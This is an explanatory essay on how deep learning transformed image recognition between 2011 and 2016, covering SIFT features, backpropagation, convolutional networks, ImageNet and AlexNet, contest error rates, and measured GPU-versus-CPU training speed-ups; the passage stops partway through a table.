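# Deep learning and the leap in computer vision, 2011 to 2016: what GPUs and open-source tools contributed

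## Neural networks, graphics chips and image contests: the background

Image recognition is the part of computer vision in which a program names what a photograph shows. For decades, researchers worked out by hand how to turn pixels into features a program could compare, then used a fairly simple statistical method to assign a label. Between 2011 and 2016, deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, went from a minority interest to the standard method, and error rates in the field's main contest fell several-fold. The new networks ran on graphics chips built for video games, and within a few years researchers were sharing free software for training them. Collections of labelled photographs also grew far larger during this period, and algorithms improved, so it is unclear how much the chips and software contributed to the speed of progress.

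### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel. A 256 by 256 image has 196,608 numbers, and a small movement of the camera changes nearly all of them, so comparing two photographs number by number works badly. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) describe the traditional solution as a system of two modules. A feature extractor, usually written by hand, reduces the image to a shorter list of numbers that stays roughly the same when the object shifts or bends a little. A classifier, which learns from examples, turns that list into a label.

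The best-known feature extractor of the 2000s was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). It measures the direction and strength of the steepest change in brightness at each point in a small patch of the image. It then divides the patch into a four-by-four grid and, within each cell, adds up the strengths separately for eight directions. The resulting 128 numbers barely change if the whole scene gets brighter. A recognition program computes these numbers for patches all over the photograph and pools them into one long list.

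The classifier was typically a support vector machine. For a category such as "strawberry", training finds a weight for each number in the list so that the weighted sum is positive for strawberries and negative for everything else. Many boundaries might separate the two groups of training images, and the support vector machine picks the one that leaves the widest gap between them. It allows some errors when no boundary separates the groups completely. With 1,000 categories, the program can train 1,000 such machines and guess the categories with the highest scores. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, report that the winners of the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, applied support vector machines to hand-designed image descriptions.

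Only the last stage of such a system learns. LeCun and colleagues complained that accuracy therefore depended on the designer's ability to come up with good features, and that this work had to be repeated for every new problem.

### Networks that learn their own features

A neural network extends the learning down to the pixels. Its basic unit, the neuron, is a small sum. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the total input to a neuron with three incoming connections as

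x = w₁f(z₁) + w₂f(z₂) + w₃f(z₃)

where each f(z) is the output of a neuron in the layer below and each w is a weight, a number that training can change. The neuron then passes on f(x). In their network f(x) is simply the larger of x and zero. If the three incoming outputs are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and the weights are 0.5, −1 and 2, the total is 0.5 and the neuron passes on 0.5. Change the last weight to −2 and the total falls to −0.5, so the neuron passes on zero. The weights, together with a constant that most neurons add to the sum, are the network's parameters.

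Training starts from random weights. The program runs a labelled image through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and moves every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to find the direction for every weight in a single backward sweep through the layers. Changing the weights one at a time to measure their effect on the error would take a separate run of the network for each weight.

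A chain of two neurons shows how backpropagation works. The input is 1 and the weights are 2 and 3, so the first neuron outputs 2 and the second outputs 6. The correct output is 5, and the error is half the squared difference. The error therefore changes at a rate of 6 − 5 = 1 as the output changes. For the second weight, the rate is that 1 times the neuron's input: 1 × 2 = 2. For the first weight, the backward sweep multiplies the same 1 by the second weight and then by the original input: 1 × 3 × 1 = 3. Subtracting a hundredth of each rate from its weight changes the weights to 1.97 and 2.98, which lowers the output from 6 to about 5.87, slightly closer to 5. In a large network, the sweep reuses the results from each layer to compute the rates for the layer below, so it takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

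*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014), a survey that focuses heavily on who deserves credit for what, traces backpropagation to the 1960s and 1970s and its first use on neural networks to 1981. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular.

An ordinary network connects every neuron to every number in the layer below, which is wasteful for images. A convolutional layer uses the facts that nearby pixels are related and that a detector useful in one corner is probably useful in another. LeNet-5, the network in LeCun and colleagues' 1998 paper, takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each neuron in its first layer receives input from a window of 5 by 5 pixels and so has 25 weights and one constant. The layer applies the same 26 parameters at every position of the window, 28 across and 28 down, and the 784 results form a "feature map"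 that might show where the image contains a vertical edge. The first layer has six such maps, which need 6 × 26 = 156 parameters, whereas connecting the same neurons to every pixel, each with its own weights, would take nearly five million. The next layer averages each map over blocks of two by two, because the rough position of an edge matters more than the exact one. Further layers repeat the pattern and combine edges into corners, strokes and finally digits.

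### The digit readers, and why the field moved on

By the end of the 1980s, Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories had a neural network reading handwritten digits from real post. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) used 9,298 handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, along with some printed digits. Training on about 9,800 of the images took three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 3.4% of the test images. To reduce the error on handwritten digits to 1%, it had to reject 9% of them. That result is slightly optimistic because the researchers set the rejection thresholds using the test digits.

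LeNet-5 was in large-scale commercial use in the 1990s, in machines that the NCR Corporation built to read bank cheques. LeCun and colleagues give the volume as several million cheques a day in their paper's abstract, but as millions a month in the body.

It did not win over the rest of computer vision. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a Princeton course in autumn 2008 in which neural networks came across as a backwater. By that account, attempts to move from digits to larger and more complex images had gone badly, and many researchers had switched to support vector machines, which had more elegant mathematics. Schmidhuber adds that by the late 1980s researchers had found networks with many layers hard to train in practice. In the prologue to a 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky,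 Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They write that most vision researchers thought a good system needed careful design by someone who understood the task.

In the same prologue, they say the earlier attempts failed because deep networks needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". This is the winners' view, written five years after they won, but the difference in scale is real. LeNet-5 had about 60,000 parameters. AlexNet, the convolutional network with which the three won the 2012 ImageNet contest by roughly ten percentage points, had 60 million, with only one more layer. The number of connections, a better guide to the arithmetic needed for each image, rose from about 345,000 to 630 million.

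### Graphics chips, CUDA and the FLOP

A computer's main processor, the central processing unit (CPU), has a small number of powerful cores and works through a program largely step by step, which suits software such as a word processor. A three-dimensional game has to calculate the colour of a million or more pixels many times a second, in much the same way for each. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is suited to this because it has hundreds or thousands of simple cores that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. The GTX 580, the Nvidia card used for AlexNet, had 512 cores.

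Computing a convolutional layer, like drawing a game screen, involves many independent calculations. AlexNet's first layer produces 290,400 outputs, each a sum of 363 products over a small window of the image. A graphics chip can compute hundreds of these outputs at the same time because none depends on another.

Graphics chips were awkward to use for this at first. According to Peddie (2026), in *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*, GPUs became programmable around 2001, but researchers who wanted them for other work had to express their calculations as graphics operations. CUDA, which Nvidia announced in 2006 and released in 2007, let them write in the ordinary programming language C. The programmer writes a short routine, and the chip runs many copies of it in parallel on different pieces of the data. Nvidia intended CUDA for scientific jobs such as weather simulation. Investors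 disliked the expense, and Understanding AI reports that downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. The games industry therefore determined when cheap parallel arithmetic arrived, independently of developments in neural networks.

Computing work is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of operations per second. Each connection in a network requires one multiplication and one addition, so running one image through AlexNet takes about 1.3 billion FLOP. Training takes around three times as much work per image, because the backward sweep requires roughly twice as much as the forward one. The 2012 team showed the network 1.2 million images about 90 times each, which took roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in total.

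Le Cun and colleagues ran their finished digit reader on a signal-processing chip with a peak speed of 12.5 million multiply-and-add steps a second, or 25 million FLOP/s. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken about 500 years, compared with the five to six days it took on two GTX 580 cards.

### How ImageNet was made

Fei-Fei Li, then a new professor at Princeton, began ImageNet in 2007, aiming to cover most of the nouns in English. Her team took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "whippet" sits below "dog". They collected candidate pictures by entering the category names into image search engines. To get past the limit on results per search, they added words from the parent category ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

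Li and her student Jia Deng then worked out that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to check the pictures. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people around the world do small tasks for small payments, cut that to about two years. Each worker saw a definition and a set of candidate images, and marked the images that fitted. Because workers make mistakes and disagree, several voted on each image, with more votes for harder categories. Russakovsky and colleagues mention that an image of a Burmese cat might need five voters, while one for the的 general category "cat" needed far fewer. When they later checked 1,500 contest images, they found five wrong labels.

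The team presented ImageNet as a poster at a 2009 conference, where it drew little notice. In autumn 2009 the dataset had 8.9 million images in about 10,000 categories. The usual figure of 14 million refers to a later version, which in August 2014 had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

Li started the contest in 2010, partly to draw attention to the data. It used a subset with about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, in 1,000 categories, none of them a subdivision of another. Entrants then labelled 100,000 or more new photographs whose answers the organisers kept back. The contest was modelled on PASCAL VOC, which had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images in 2010. The organisers replaced 321 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, when the new categories were dog breeds, so scores from the first three years come from slightly different tests.

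Scoring raised a problem of its own. Each photograph carries one label, but a picture labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and a program that answers "apple" has not really failed. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 error is the share of test images for which the correct label is not among the five:

error = (number of images with no correct guess among five) ÷ (number of test images)

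Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%. On 100,000 test images, each percentage point of error represents 1,000 images. Top-1 error, which counts only the program's first choice, is always at least as high as top-5 error. In the early contests, both measures ranked the entrants in the same order.

### Chronology

Most of the dates below come from Russakovsky and colleagues, from Schmidhuber, and from Hsu's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025), a history from the Computer History Museum. Caffe and TensorFlow are frameworks, which are software libraries that let a researcher describe a network in a few lines and train it on a GPU without writing GPU code.

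| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Nvidia announces CUDA |
| 2007 | Nvidia releases CUDA; Li starts work on ImageNet at Princeton |
| 2009 | Li's team presents ImageNet; Hinton's group trains a speech network with CUDA |
| 2010 | The first ImageNet contest takes place |
| 2011 | DanNet, a convolutional network trained on GPUs in Switzerland, wins four smaller image contests |
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest |
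| 2013 | Clarifai wins the ImageNet classification task |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet wins the ImageNet classification task; Berkeley researchers publish a paper on Caffe |
| 2015 | He and colleagues publish their paper on residual networks; Google releases TensorFlow |
| 2016 | The seventh ImageNet contest takes place |

### Four candidate causes

Explanations of the jump draw on four things: cheap parallel chips, shared tools such as CUDA and the frameworks, large labelled datasets, and better algorithms. LeCun and colleagues had already given similar reasons in 1998, when they attributed progress in handwriting recognition to low-cost machines with fast arithmetic, large databases and more powerful learning techniques.

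In a few cases before 2012, some of the ingredients were present and others missing. The 2011 contest had ImageNet's data but produced no leap, even though the winner of its localization task, in which a program must also mark where the object is, trained its support vector machine on a GPU. DanNet had the GPU and the convolutional network but competed on smaller datasets, and Hsu judges that its wins did not move the field. These cases suggest that the ingredients had to be combined, which is also how Hsu reads the history. But they are weak evidence, since the systems differed in many other ways and a few contests are not a controlled comparison.

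If the ingredients did need each other, the credit is hard to divide, even in principle. A very large network might gain nothing from a small dataset because it merely memorises the examples, while a small network might gain nothing from a very large dataset because it lacks the capacity to learn from the extra images. If the large network and large dataset together cut the error rate by ten percentage points, removing either the data or the chips that made the network practical to train would lose all ten. Each could then be credited with the whole improvement, and any split would depend on which one the analyst added last.

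The categories also overlap. The simple max(0, x) neuron is an algorithmic idea, but its main benefit was faster training, which a better chip would also have provided. Dropout, which randomly switches off half the neurons in some layers during training to discourage memorising, is also an algorithmic idea, but it roughly doubled the number of training steps, so it was useful only to people with computing power to spare. For AlexNet, a program cropped and mirrored the training photographs to make 2,048 variants of each one, which in a sense provided more data.

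Caffe and TensorFlow came out after the 2012 contest, so they cannot have helped to win it, though they may have helped the method spread afterwards. CUDA and cuda-convnet, the GPU code that Krizhevsky had already written for a smaller set of images, did help. The chips, the data and the new algorithms were used together in the same training runs, on one computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, so timing cannot separate their effects.

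## The contest results and the size of the jump

Contests give the clearest record of how fast image recognition improved, because every team labels the same pictures and the organisers mark the results. The ImageNet contest changed researchers' minds, but a network running on graphics chips had already had a striking win in a road-sign contest a year before AlexNet.

### Road signs, 2011

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark tested how well programs could distinguish 43 kinds of road sign. The organisers took the pictures from about ten hours of video filmed from a car, so some are blurred or overexposed, and the smallest are 15 pixels across. IDSIA, the Swiss research institute behind DanNet, won the final at a neural-network conference in 2011. Its team used its own GPU code to train 25 convolutional networks and averaged their outputs.

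In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) also tested people on the 12,630 pictures from the final. Thirty-two volunteers each labelled a share of the pictures, and the person who had done best of eight in a trial run labelled them all.

| Entrant | Error |
|---|---|
| IDSIA, committee of convolutional networks | 0.54% |
| Best person | 0.78% |
| Average of 32 people | 1.16% |
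| Sermanet and LeCun, convolutional network | 1.69% |
| Random forest (a vote among 500 decision trees) on hand-designed features | 3.86% |
| Linear classifier on hand-designed features | 4.32% |

*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports that people made twice as many errors as its system, which is true of the average volunteer, but the best person made only about 1.4 times as many. In the online round before the conference, people had an error of 0.19% and IDSIA had 1.02%, according to *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011). The pictures differed between the rounds, so the contest is weak evidence that the networks recognised signs better than people do. It is much stronger evidence that they beat hand-designed features, since convolutional networks took the top two places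 among the programs in both rounds.

IDSIA's win drew far less notice than AlexNet's, probably because road signs looked like an easy problem. Signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, and each contest picture showed a single sign, already cut out. Even the linear classifier, which needs very little computing, got 95.7% right, a result that Stallkamp and colleagues call striking. IDSIA eliminated seven-eighths of that classifier's errors, a much larger share than AlexNet eliminated of its nearest rival's, but this raised accuracy by less than four percentage points. Little room for improvement remained, and a later record on the leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik, which ran the contest, is 99.71%.

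The size of the ImageNet dataset explains less of the jump than it might seem to. Cireşan and colleagues also cut the best published error on handwritten Chinese characters from 10.0% to 6.5%. That task had 3,755 categories and 939,000 training images, about three-quarters as many images as the ImageNet contest supplied. But results on road signs and characters could not show whether convolutional networks would work on ordinary photographs.

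### The ImageNet winners

The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and cover only entries trained solely on the contest's own images. The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015).

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error | Share of previous winner's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs America, with two universities | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% | – |
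| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Hand-designed features, support vector machines | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Five convolutional networks, averaged | 16.42% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several convolutional networks, averaged | 11.74% | 29% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Deeper and wider convolutional network, with layers that limit the extra computing | 6.66% | 43% |
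| 2015 | Microsoft Research Asia | Residual networks with 152 layers | 3.57% | 46% |

The error fell almost eightfold in five years. Between 2011 and 2015 it fell by a factor of about 7.2, of which AlexNet accounts for a factor of 1.6 and the three later winners for 4.6. AlexNet made the largest single cut in percentage points, 9.4, but the winners of 2014 and 2015 each removed a larger proportion of the remaining errors. Any explanation of the speed of progress therefore has to cover the three years after AlexNet's win as well as the win itself. The contest ran until 2017, but fewer than four percentage points of error remained after 2015.

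Hand-designed methods seem to have reached a limit. The runner-up in 2012, a University of Tokyo team, had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The same laboratory had cut its error rate from 44.6% in 2010 to 36.0% in 2011, so its yearly gains of nine or ten points were as large as the AlexNet jump, but it was catching up with teams that had stopped improving. Oxford and Xerox finished just behind it in 2012, at 27.0% and 27.1%. Part of the stall may come from that year's new dog-breed categories, which presumably made the test harder.

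Russakovsky and colleagues describe no deep network in the first two contests. In 2012 one of the six teams used one. In 2013, when 24 teams took part, the "vast majority" of entries did, and in 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did. The organisers give no exact percentages for those two years. Rivals caught up quickly. Of the 18 teams in the 2013 classification task, nine beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate, and all but two beat the 26.2% that had earned second place a year earlier. By 2016, entrants in the detection task were describing their systems on ImageNet's results page by naming the published network they had started from, such as ResNet, VGG16 or GoogLeNet.

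### AlexNet's three scores

Writers quote different error rates for AlexNet, because its makers reported several for the 2012 contest.

| What the Toronto team ran | Extra training images | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | No | 18.2% |
| Five networks, averaged | No | 16.4% |
| Seven networks, averaged, two of them first trained on the whole of ImageNet | Yes | 15.3% |

The 18.2% error rate was measured on the validation images, a labelled set that teams use to check their systems, but the team found that its validation and test scores never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points. For the 15.3% entry, the team first trained two of the networks on 15 million images in 22,000 categories, then trained them further on the contest's 1,000 categories.

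AlexNet's 16.4% error rate is the figure to compare with earlier winners, since they also used only the supplied images. Averaging gave AlexNet no special advantage, because NEC's winning entry in 2010 averaged six models and the Tokyo team in 2012 averaged several classifiers. The abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* compares 15.3% with Tokyo's 26.2%, a lead of 10.9 points. On equal data the lead was 9.8 points, and a single network would still have won by 8 points.

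The gap is too large to be explained by chance in which test images were chosen. To check this, Russakovsky and colleagues drew new samples from the 100,000 test images, with repeats allowed, at least 20,000 times and rescored the entries on each sample. In 99.9% of the samples, AlexNet's error was between 16.0% and 16.8%, and Tokyo's was between 25.7% and 26.7%.

A more serious problem in comparing years is that the categories changed between 2010 and 2012. But the Toronto team also ran a network on the 2010 test, so three methods can be compared on the same pictures. NEC's winning system had an error of 28.2%, the best hand-designed system published since then 25.7%, and AlexNet 17.0%. The answers to the 2010 test were public and the team did most of its experiments on that version, which could have inflated its score. But the answers for 2012 were secret, and the lead there was about as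 large. The network also cut the best published error from 60.9% to 40.9% on a much bigger problem, an older version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories.

### How many years of progress at once?

Judging a nine-point drop requires knowing how fast the error was already falling. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures such jumps by how many years they would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, and looks for any larger than ten years. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this one at three, four or six years, depending on the scale.

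The scale matters because a percentage point becomes harder to remove as the error shrinks. Going from 2% to 1% is harder than going from 50% to 49%. On a logarithmic scale, steady progress means removing the same proportion of the errors each year. The third scale uses the reciprocal of the error, which is the number of images a program labels for each mistake. The winner's number was 3.5 in 2010, 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 in 2012.

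On each scale, the size of the jump is

years = (change from 2011 to 2012) ÷ (change from 2010 to 2011) − 1

The formula subtracts one because a year of ordinary progress was due in 2012 anyway. With errors of 28.2%, 25.8% and 16.4%, it reproduces AI Impacts' figures:

| Scale | Change 2010–11 | Change 2011–12 | Ratio | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
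| Logarithm (base 2) of the error | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Images per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

By this measure AlexNet was well ahead of its time but fell short of AI Impacts' ten-year mark on every scale.

The weak part of the calculation is the earlier trend, which rests on two contests. Any curve can pass through two points, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the trend before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The result is also very sensitive to the 2011 score, because a small change there alters the divisor a great deal. Moving that score by a single percentage point has the following effect:

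| 2011 winning error | Jump in points | Jump in logarithms | Jump in images per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 26.8% | 6.4 years | 8.6 years | 11.8 years |

If the winning error rate in 2011 had been one point higher, the jump would have been equivalent to nearly twelve years of progress instead of six, putting it past the ten-year mark. Only four teams took part that year, and without Xerox the winning error rate would have been 31.0%, worse than in 2010. The formula would then have had no sensible answer, because the trend would have been toward higher error.

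Using the 2010 test for all three methods avoids the problem of changing categories. The best hand-designed result on that test was 25.7%, in 2011. Comparing it with AlexNet's 17.0% reduces the estimated jump to about 2.5, 3.5 or 4.8 years, depending on the method. Another option is to measure AlexNet's lead over its rivals in the 2012 contest. The best hand-designed entry improved from 28.2% in 2010 to 26.2% in 2012, or one point a year, so AlexNet's 9.8-point lead equals almost ten years of progress at that rate. This estimate is probably too high because it depends on the harder dog-breed categories. AlexNet seems to have arrived several years early, but the data do not seem to support a more exact number.

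### Did the gains hold up outside the contest?

A falling error rate could mean that programs had become good at this contest and little else. One common check is to compare them with people. Russakovsky and colleagues had an annotator practise on 500 images and then label 1,500 test images, at about one a minute, with 13 example pictures beside each category name. The annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, had a top-5 error of 12.0%.

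The 5.1% error rate that became known as human performance is one person's score on 1,500 images. Sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. Microsoft's 3.57% in 2015 is below that range, but it came from averaging several networks. The best single network had an error rate of 4.5%, which is within the range.

The first annotator and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes. Of the annotator's errors, 37% were confusions between similar breeds or species, and 24% came from not remembering that the right category was on the list. A person who knew the 1,000 categories better would have scored better. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and the annotator made no mistakes of that kind.

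Untrained people do much worse at the task. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error of 19% for five people who tried it without training. AlexNet passed that level in 2012, three years before a program passed the trained annotator. The sample was only five acquaintances, who had no time limit, but the result fits the second annotator's poor score, and both suggest that the task depends heavily on practice. Beating people at it shows that a program has learned ImageNet's categories well, but is much weaker evidence of how well it sees in general.

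A second worry is that researchers had tuned their systems to the test. The contest used the same 100,000 test images from 2012 to 2014, and anyone who tries many versions of a program and keeps the one with the best score is fitting it to those images, even without seeing the answers. In the road-sign contest, a few teams did this openly by flooding the online leaderboard with slight variations of their entries, and Stallkamp and colleagues had to impose a limit of ten submissions.

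*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) collected a new set of test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as possible, and ran existing classifiers on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but classifiers that beat their predecessors on the old photographs beat them by even more on the new ones. Gains that came from tuning to the old test should have shrunk on new photographs, so the yearly progress looks real. The error rates themselves, however, apply to one collection of photographs and can be much higher on a slightly harder one.

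The third check is whether the networks helped with other tasks. In object detection, a program has to find every object in a picture, draw a box around it and name it. The usual score is mean average precision. Suppose a detector draws four boxes labeled "dog" in pictures that contain six dogs, and three of the boxes are correct. Its precision is 75%, because three of its four boxes are right, and its recall is 50%, because it found three of the six dogs. Average precision combines the precision at different levels of recall into one number for each category. The final score is the mean over all categories, and higher is better.

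On PASCAL VOC, the older contest on which Li had modelled hers, detection scores had been flat for several years. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) raised the best score by more than 30%, from about 41% or lower to 53.3%. Their system, R-CNN, picks out regions of the picture that might contain an object, then runs a convolutional network on each. PASCAL VOC has few labelled pictures, so they first trained the network on a larger labelled dataset for another task, then adjusted it for detection.

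R-CNN's results are good evidence that the networks had learned something general, because the images, task and scoring all differed from those in the ImageNet contest. But part of its gain on a small dataset came from labels that people had made for ImageNet, a larger one.

### Why the results do not settle the causes

The results table records only the error, but between 2011 and 2012 the winner's features, classifier, hardware and training time all changed. The competition also grew, from four teams in 2011 to 36 in 2014. The best of 36 attempts will usually beat the best of four even when the methods are equally good, so some of the later progress may reflect the larger number of teams.

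The contests offer a few rough comparisons of how much extra training data helped. Adding outside images lowered AlexNet's error rate from 16.4% to 15.3% in 2012 and Clarifai's from 11.7% to 11.2% in 2013. Those gains are small beside the 9.8 points that separated AlexNet from the runner-up, but they measure only the effect of adding images to the 1.2 million that every team already had. The first 1.2 million could have helped far more, but the contests can't be used to measure that because no team entered without them.

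Russakovsky and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of more data from that of better methods in ImageNet's detection task. The winning score rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014, but the organisers had also enlarged the training set between the two contests. When the University of Amsterdam team retrained its winning 2013 system on the larger set, its score rose by 3.7 points, to 26.3%. The team's new system for 2014, trained on the same images, reached 32.0%. The organisers credit that further gain of almost six points to "algorithmic innovation alone". However, the comparison controls only for data. If the new system also took more computing to train, some of the gain is due to the hardware.

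## Timing tests: how much faster graphics chips trained networks

Researchers can measure what graphics chips contributed by training the same network on a GPU and on a CPU and comparing the times. The data and the algorithm stay fixed, so any difference comes from the chips and the code written for them. Published speed-ups from 2005 to 2011 range from about 2 to 150 times. Much of that spread comes from differences in the quality of the CPU code, and a fair figure for the cards that trained AlexNet is probably closer to 10 than 100.

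### One neuron, one thread

*High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes the GPU code that IDSIA wrote in CUDA. Each running copy of a CUDA routine is called a thread, and threads are grouped into blocks that each run on one part of the chip. IDSIA's code assigns a separate thread to each neuron in a convolutional layer and a separate block to each feature map.

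Take a map of 13 by 13 neurons that receives its input from a map of 29 by 29, through a window of 5 by 5 that moves two positions at a time. The block has 169 threads, and each one does the following:

1. It starts its sum with the map's constant.
2. It multiplies the 25 numbers in its window by the 25 weights and adds the products to the sum.
3. It repeats this for every other map below that connects to its own.
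4. It applies the neuron's function to the total and writes the result to memory.

No thread had to wait for another's result. A block on the GTX 480, one of IDSIA's cards, could hold at most 1,024 threads, so the code split larger maps into one block per row.

The backward sweep is harder to divide among threads. Each upper neuron takes input from a window of 25 neurons in every connected map below, so it contributes to the rate at which the error changes with each of those 25. IDSIA's code gives each lower neuron a thread that collects the contributions from above, so no two threads write to the same place. Counting from zero, column 10 of the lower map lies inside windows 3, 4 and 5, and so does row 10, so the neuron at that spot collects from nine neurons in each connected map. Because windows overlap in this way, the more obvious method, in which each upper neuron's thread adds its contribution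 to all 25 rates, would have several threads trying to update the same number at once, and the chip would have to make them take turns.

### Why memory matters as much as arithmetic

A chip with hundreds of cores is only useful if numbers reach the cores fast enough. The GTX 280, an Nvidia card from 2008, could read 141 billion bytes a second from its own memory and had a peak speed of 311 to 933 billion FLOP/s, depending on the mix of operations (Lee, Kim and colleagues, *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, 2010). At four bytes per number, the memory could deliver about 35 billion numbers a second. To keep the cores busy, a program had to use each number in roughly 9 to 26 operations before fetching another.

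Convolution uses each number many times, whereas adding two long lists of numbers uses each number only once. The same weights apply at every position in the image, so all the threads in a block can use a weight at the same moment. Each pixel falls inside many overlapping windows and is processed by many different filters.

Graphics chips run faster when programs reuse data held in fast shared memory. In the GTX 280, each group of eight cores shared 16 kilobytes of memory that was about ten times as fast as the card's main memory (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*). In early GPU code by Alex Krizhevsky, AlexNet's first author, each block of threads copied a filter and a strip of the image into this fast memory before it started multiplying (Krizhevsky, 2009, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*). When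 he removed every read from main memory as a test, the routine ran only 2% faster, so arithmetic was limiting its speed.

Memory reads are also faster when neighbouring threads read neighbouring numbers, because the card fetches those numbers together. IDSIA's code therefore pads every row of a map to a multiple of 32 numbers, which wastes some space but keeps the rows lined up with the card's reads.

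Moving data between the computer and the card is slower still. Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices in about 20 milliseconds and attributed all but 0.5% of that time to moving data in and out of the card's memory. The 0.5% must be too low, because two billion operations in a tenth of a millisecond would be about 20 times the card's peak speed. Lee and colleagues measured 364 billion FLOP/s for matrix multiplication on the same model of card. At that speed, the arithmetic would take about 5.5 milliseconds, leaving nearly three-quarters of the time for moving data. The remedy was to keep the weights on the card throughout training and send the images over in large batches. In AlexNet's code, the CPU also prepared the next batch of cropped and mirrored photographs while the GPUs trained on the previous one.

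### The measured speed-ups

The first tests showed modest gains. *Using GPUs for machine learning algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2006) reported running a simple two-layer network a little over three times faster on a GPU than on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) reported speedups of 3.1 to 4.1 times for convolutional networks that read characters. This second project did not use CUDA, which was not yet available.

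They also sped up the CPU version by turning each convolution into one large matrix multiplication. For the first layer of LeNet-5, the program copies the 25 pixels of each of the 784 windows into a table with 784 rows and 25 columns. Multiplying this table by one that holds the six filters as columns gives all 4,704 outputs at once. The copying turns 1,024 pixels into 19,600 numbers, but programmers had already heavily optimized matrix multiplication for CPUs. This alone made the CPU version 2.4 to 3.0 times faster, so the GPU was at most 1.7 times as fast as the improved CPU code.

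With CUDA, the reported gains became much larger. Krizhevsky found that his convolutions ran 125 to 150 times faster on a GPU than on a 2.4 GHz Core 2 Duo CPU. Convolutions took up 90% of the training time for his small network. If the same share applies on a CPU, making only the convolutions 125 times faster would make the whole run 9.3 times faster, because the remaining work would take as long as before. He therefore moved the rest of the work to the GPU as well.

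Raina and colleagues trained deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled images. Most of the training time goes to multiplying matrices. For their largest layer, which had 45 million parameters, a GTX 280 processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while a dual-core CPU took almost 35 hours, so the GPU was 73 times faster. For their smallest layer, it was 13 times faster. Networks in which each group of neurons received input from only a patch of the image trained only about ten times faster on the GPU, because their multiplications were many and small, which left less for the card to do in parallel.

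IDSIA's speedups also grew with the size of the network. Small networks ran a little over 10 times faster on a GPU, since they fitted into the CPU's fast cache memory and left much of the GPU idle. The largest ran more than 60 times faster. Including data transfer, one pass through the training images took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on the CPU. Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig measured speedups of 2 to 24 times for convolutional networks of various layouts.

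| Test | Work timed | GPU | Compared with | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinkraus and colleagues | Two-layer network | – | 3 GHz Pentium 4 | Over 3 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues | Convolutional network | – | Basic CPU code | 3.1–4.1 |
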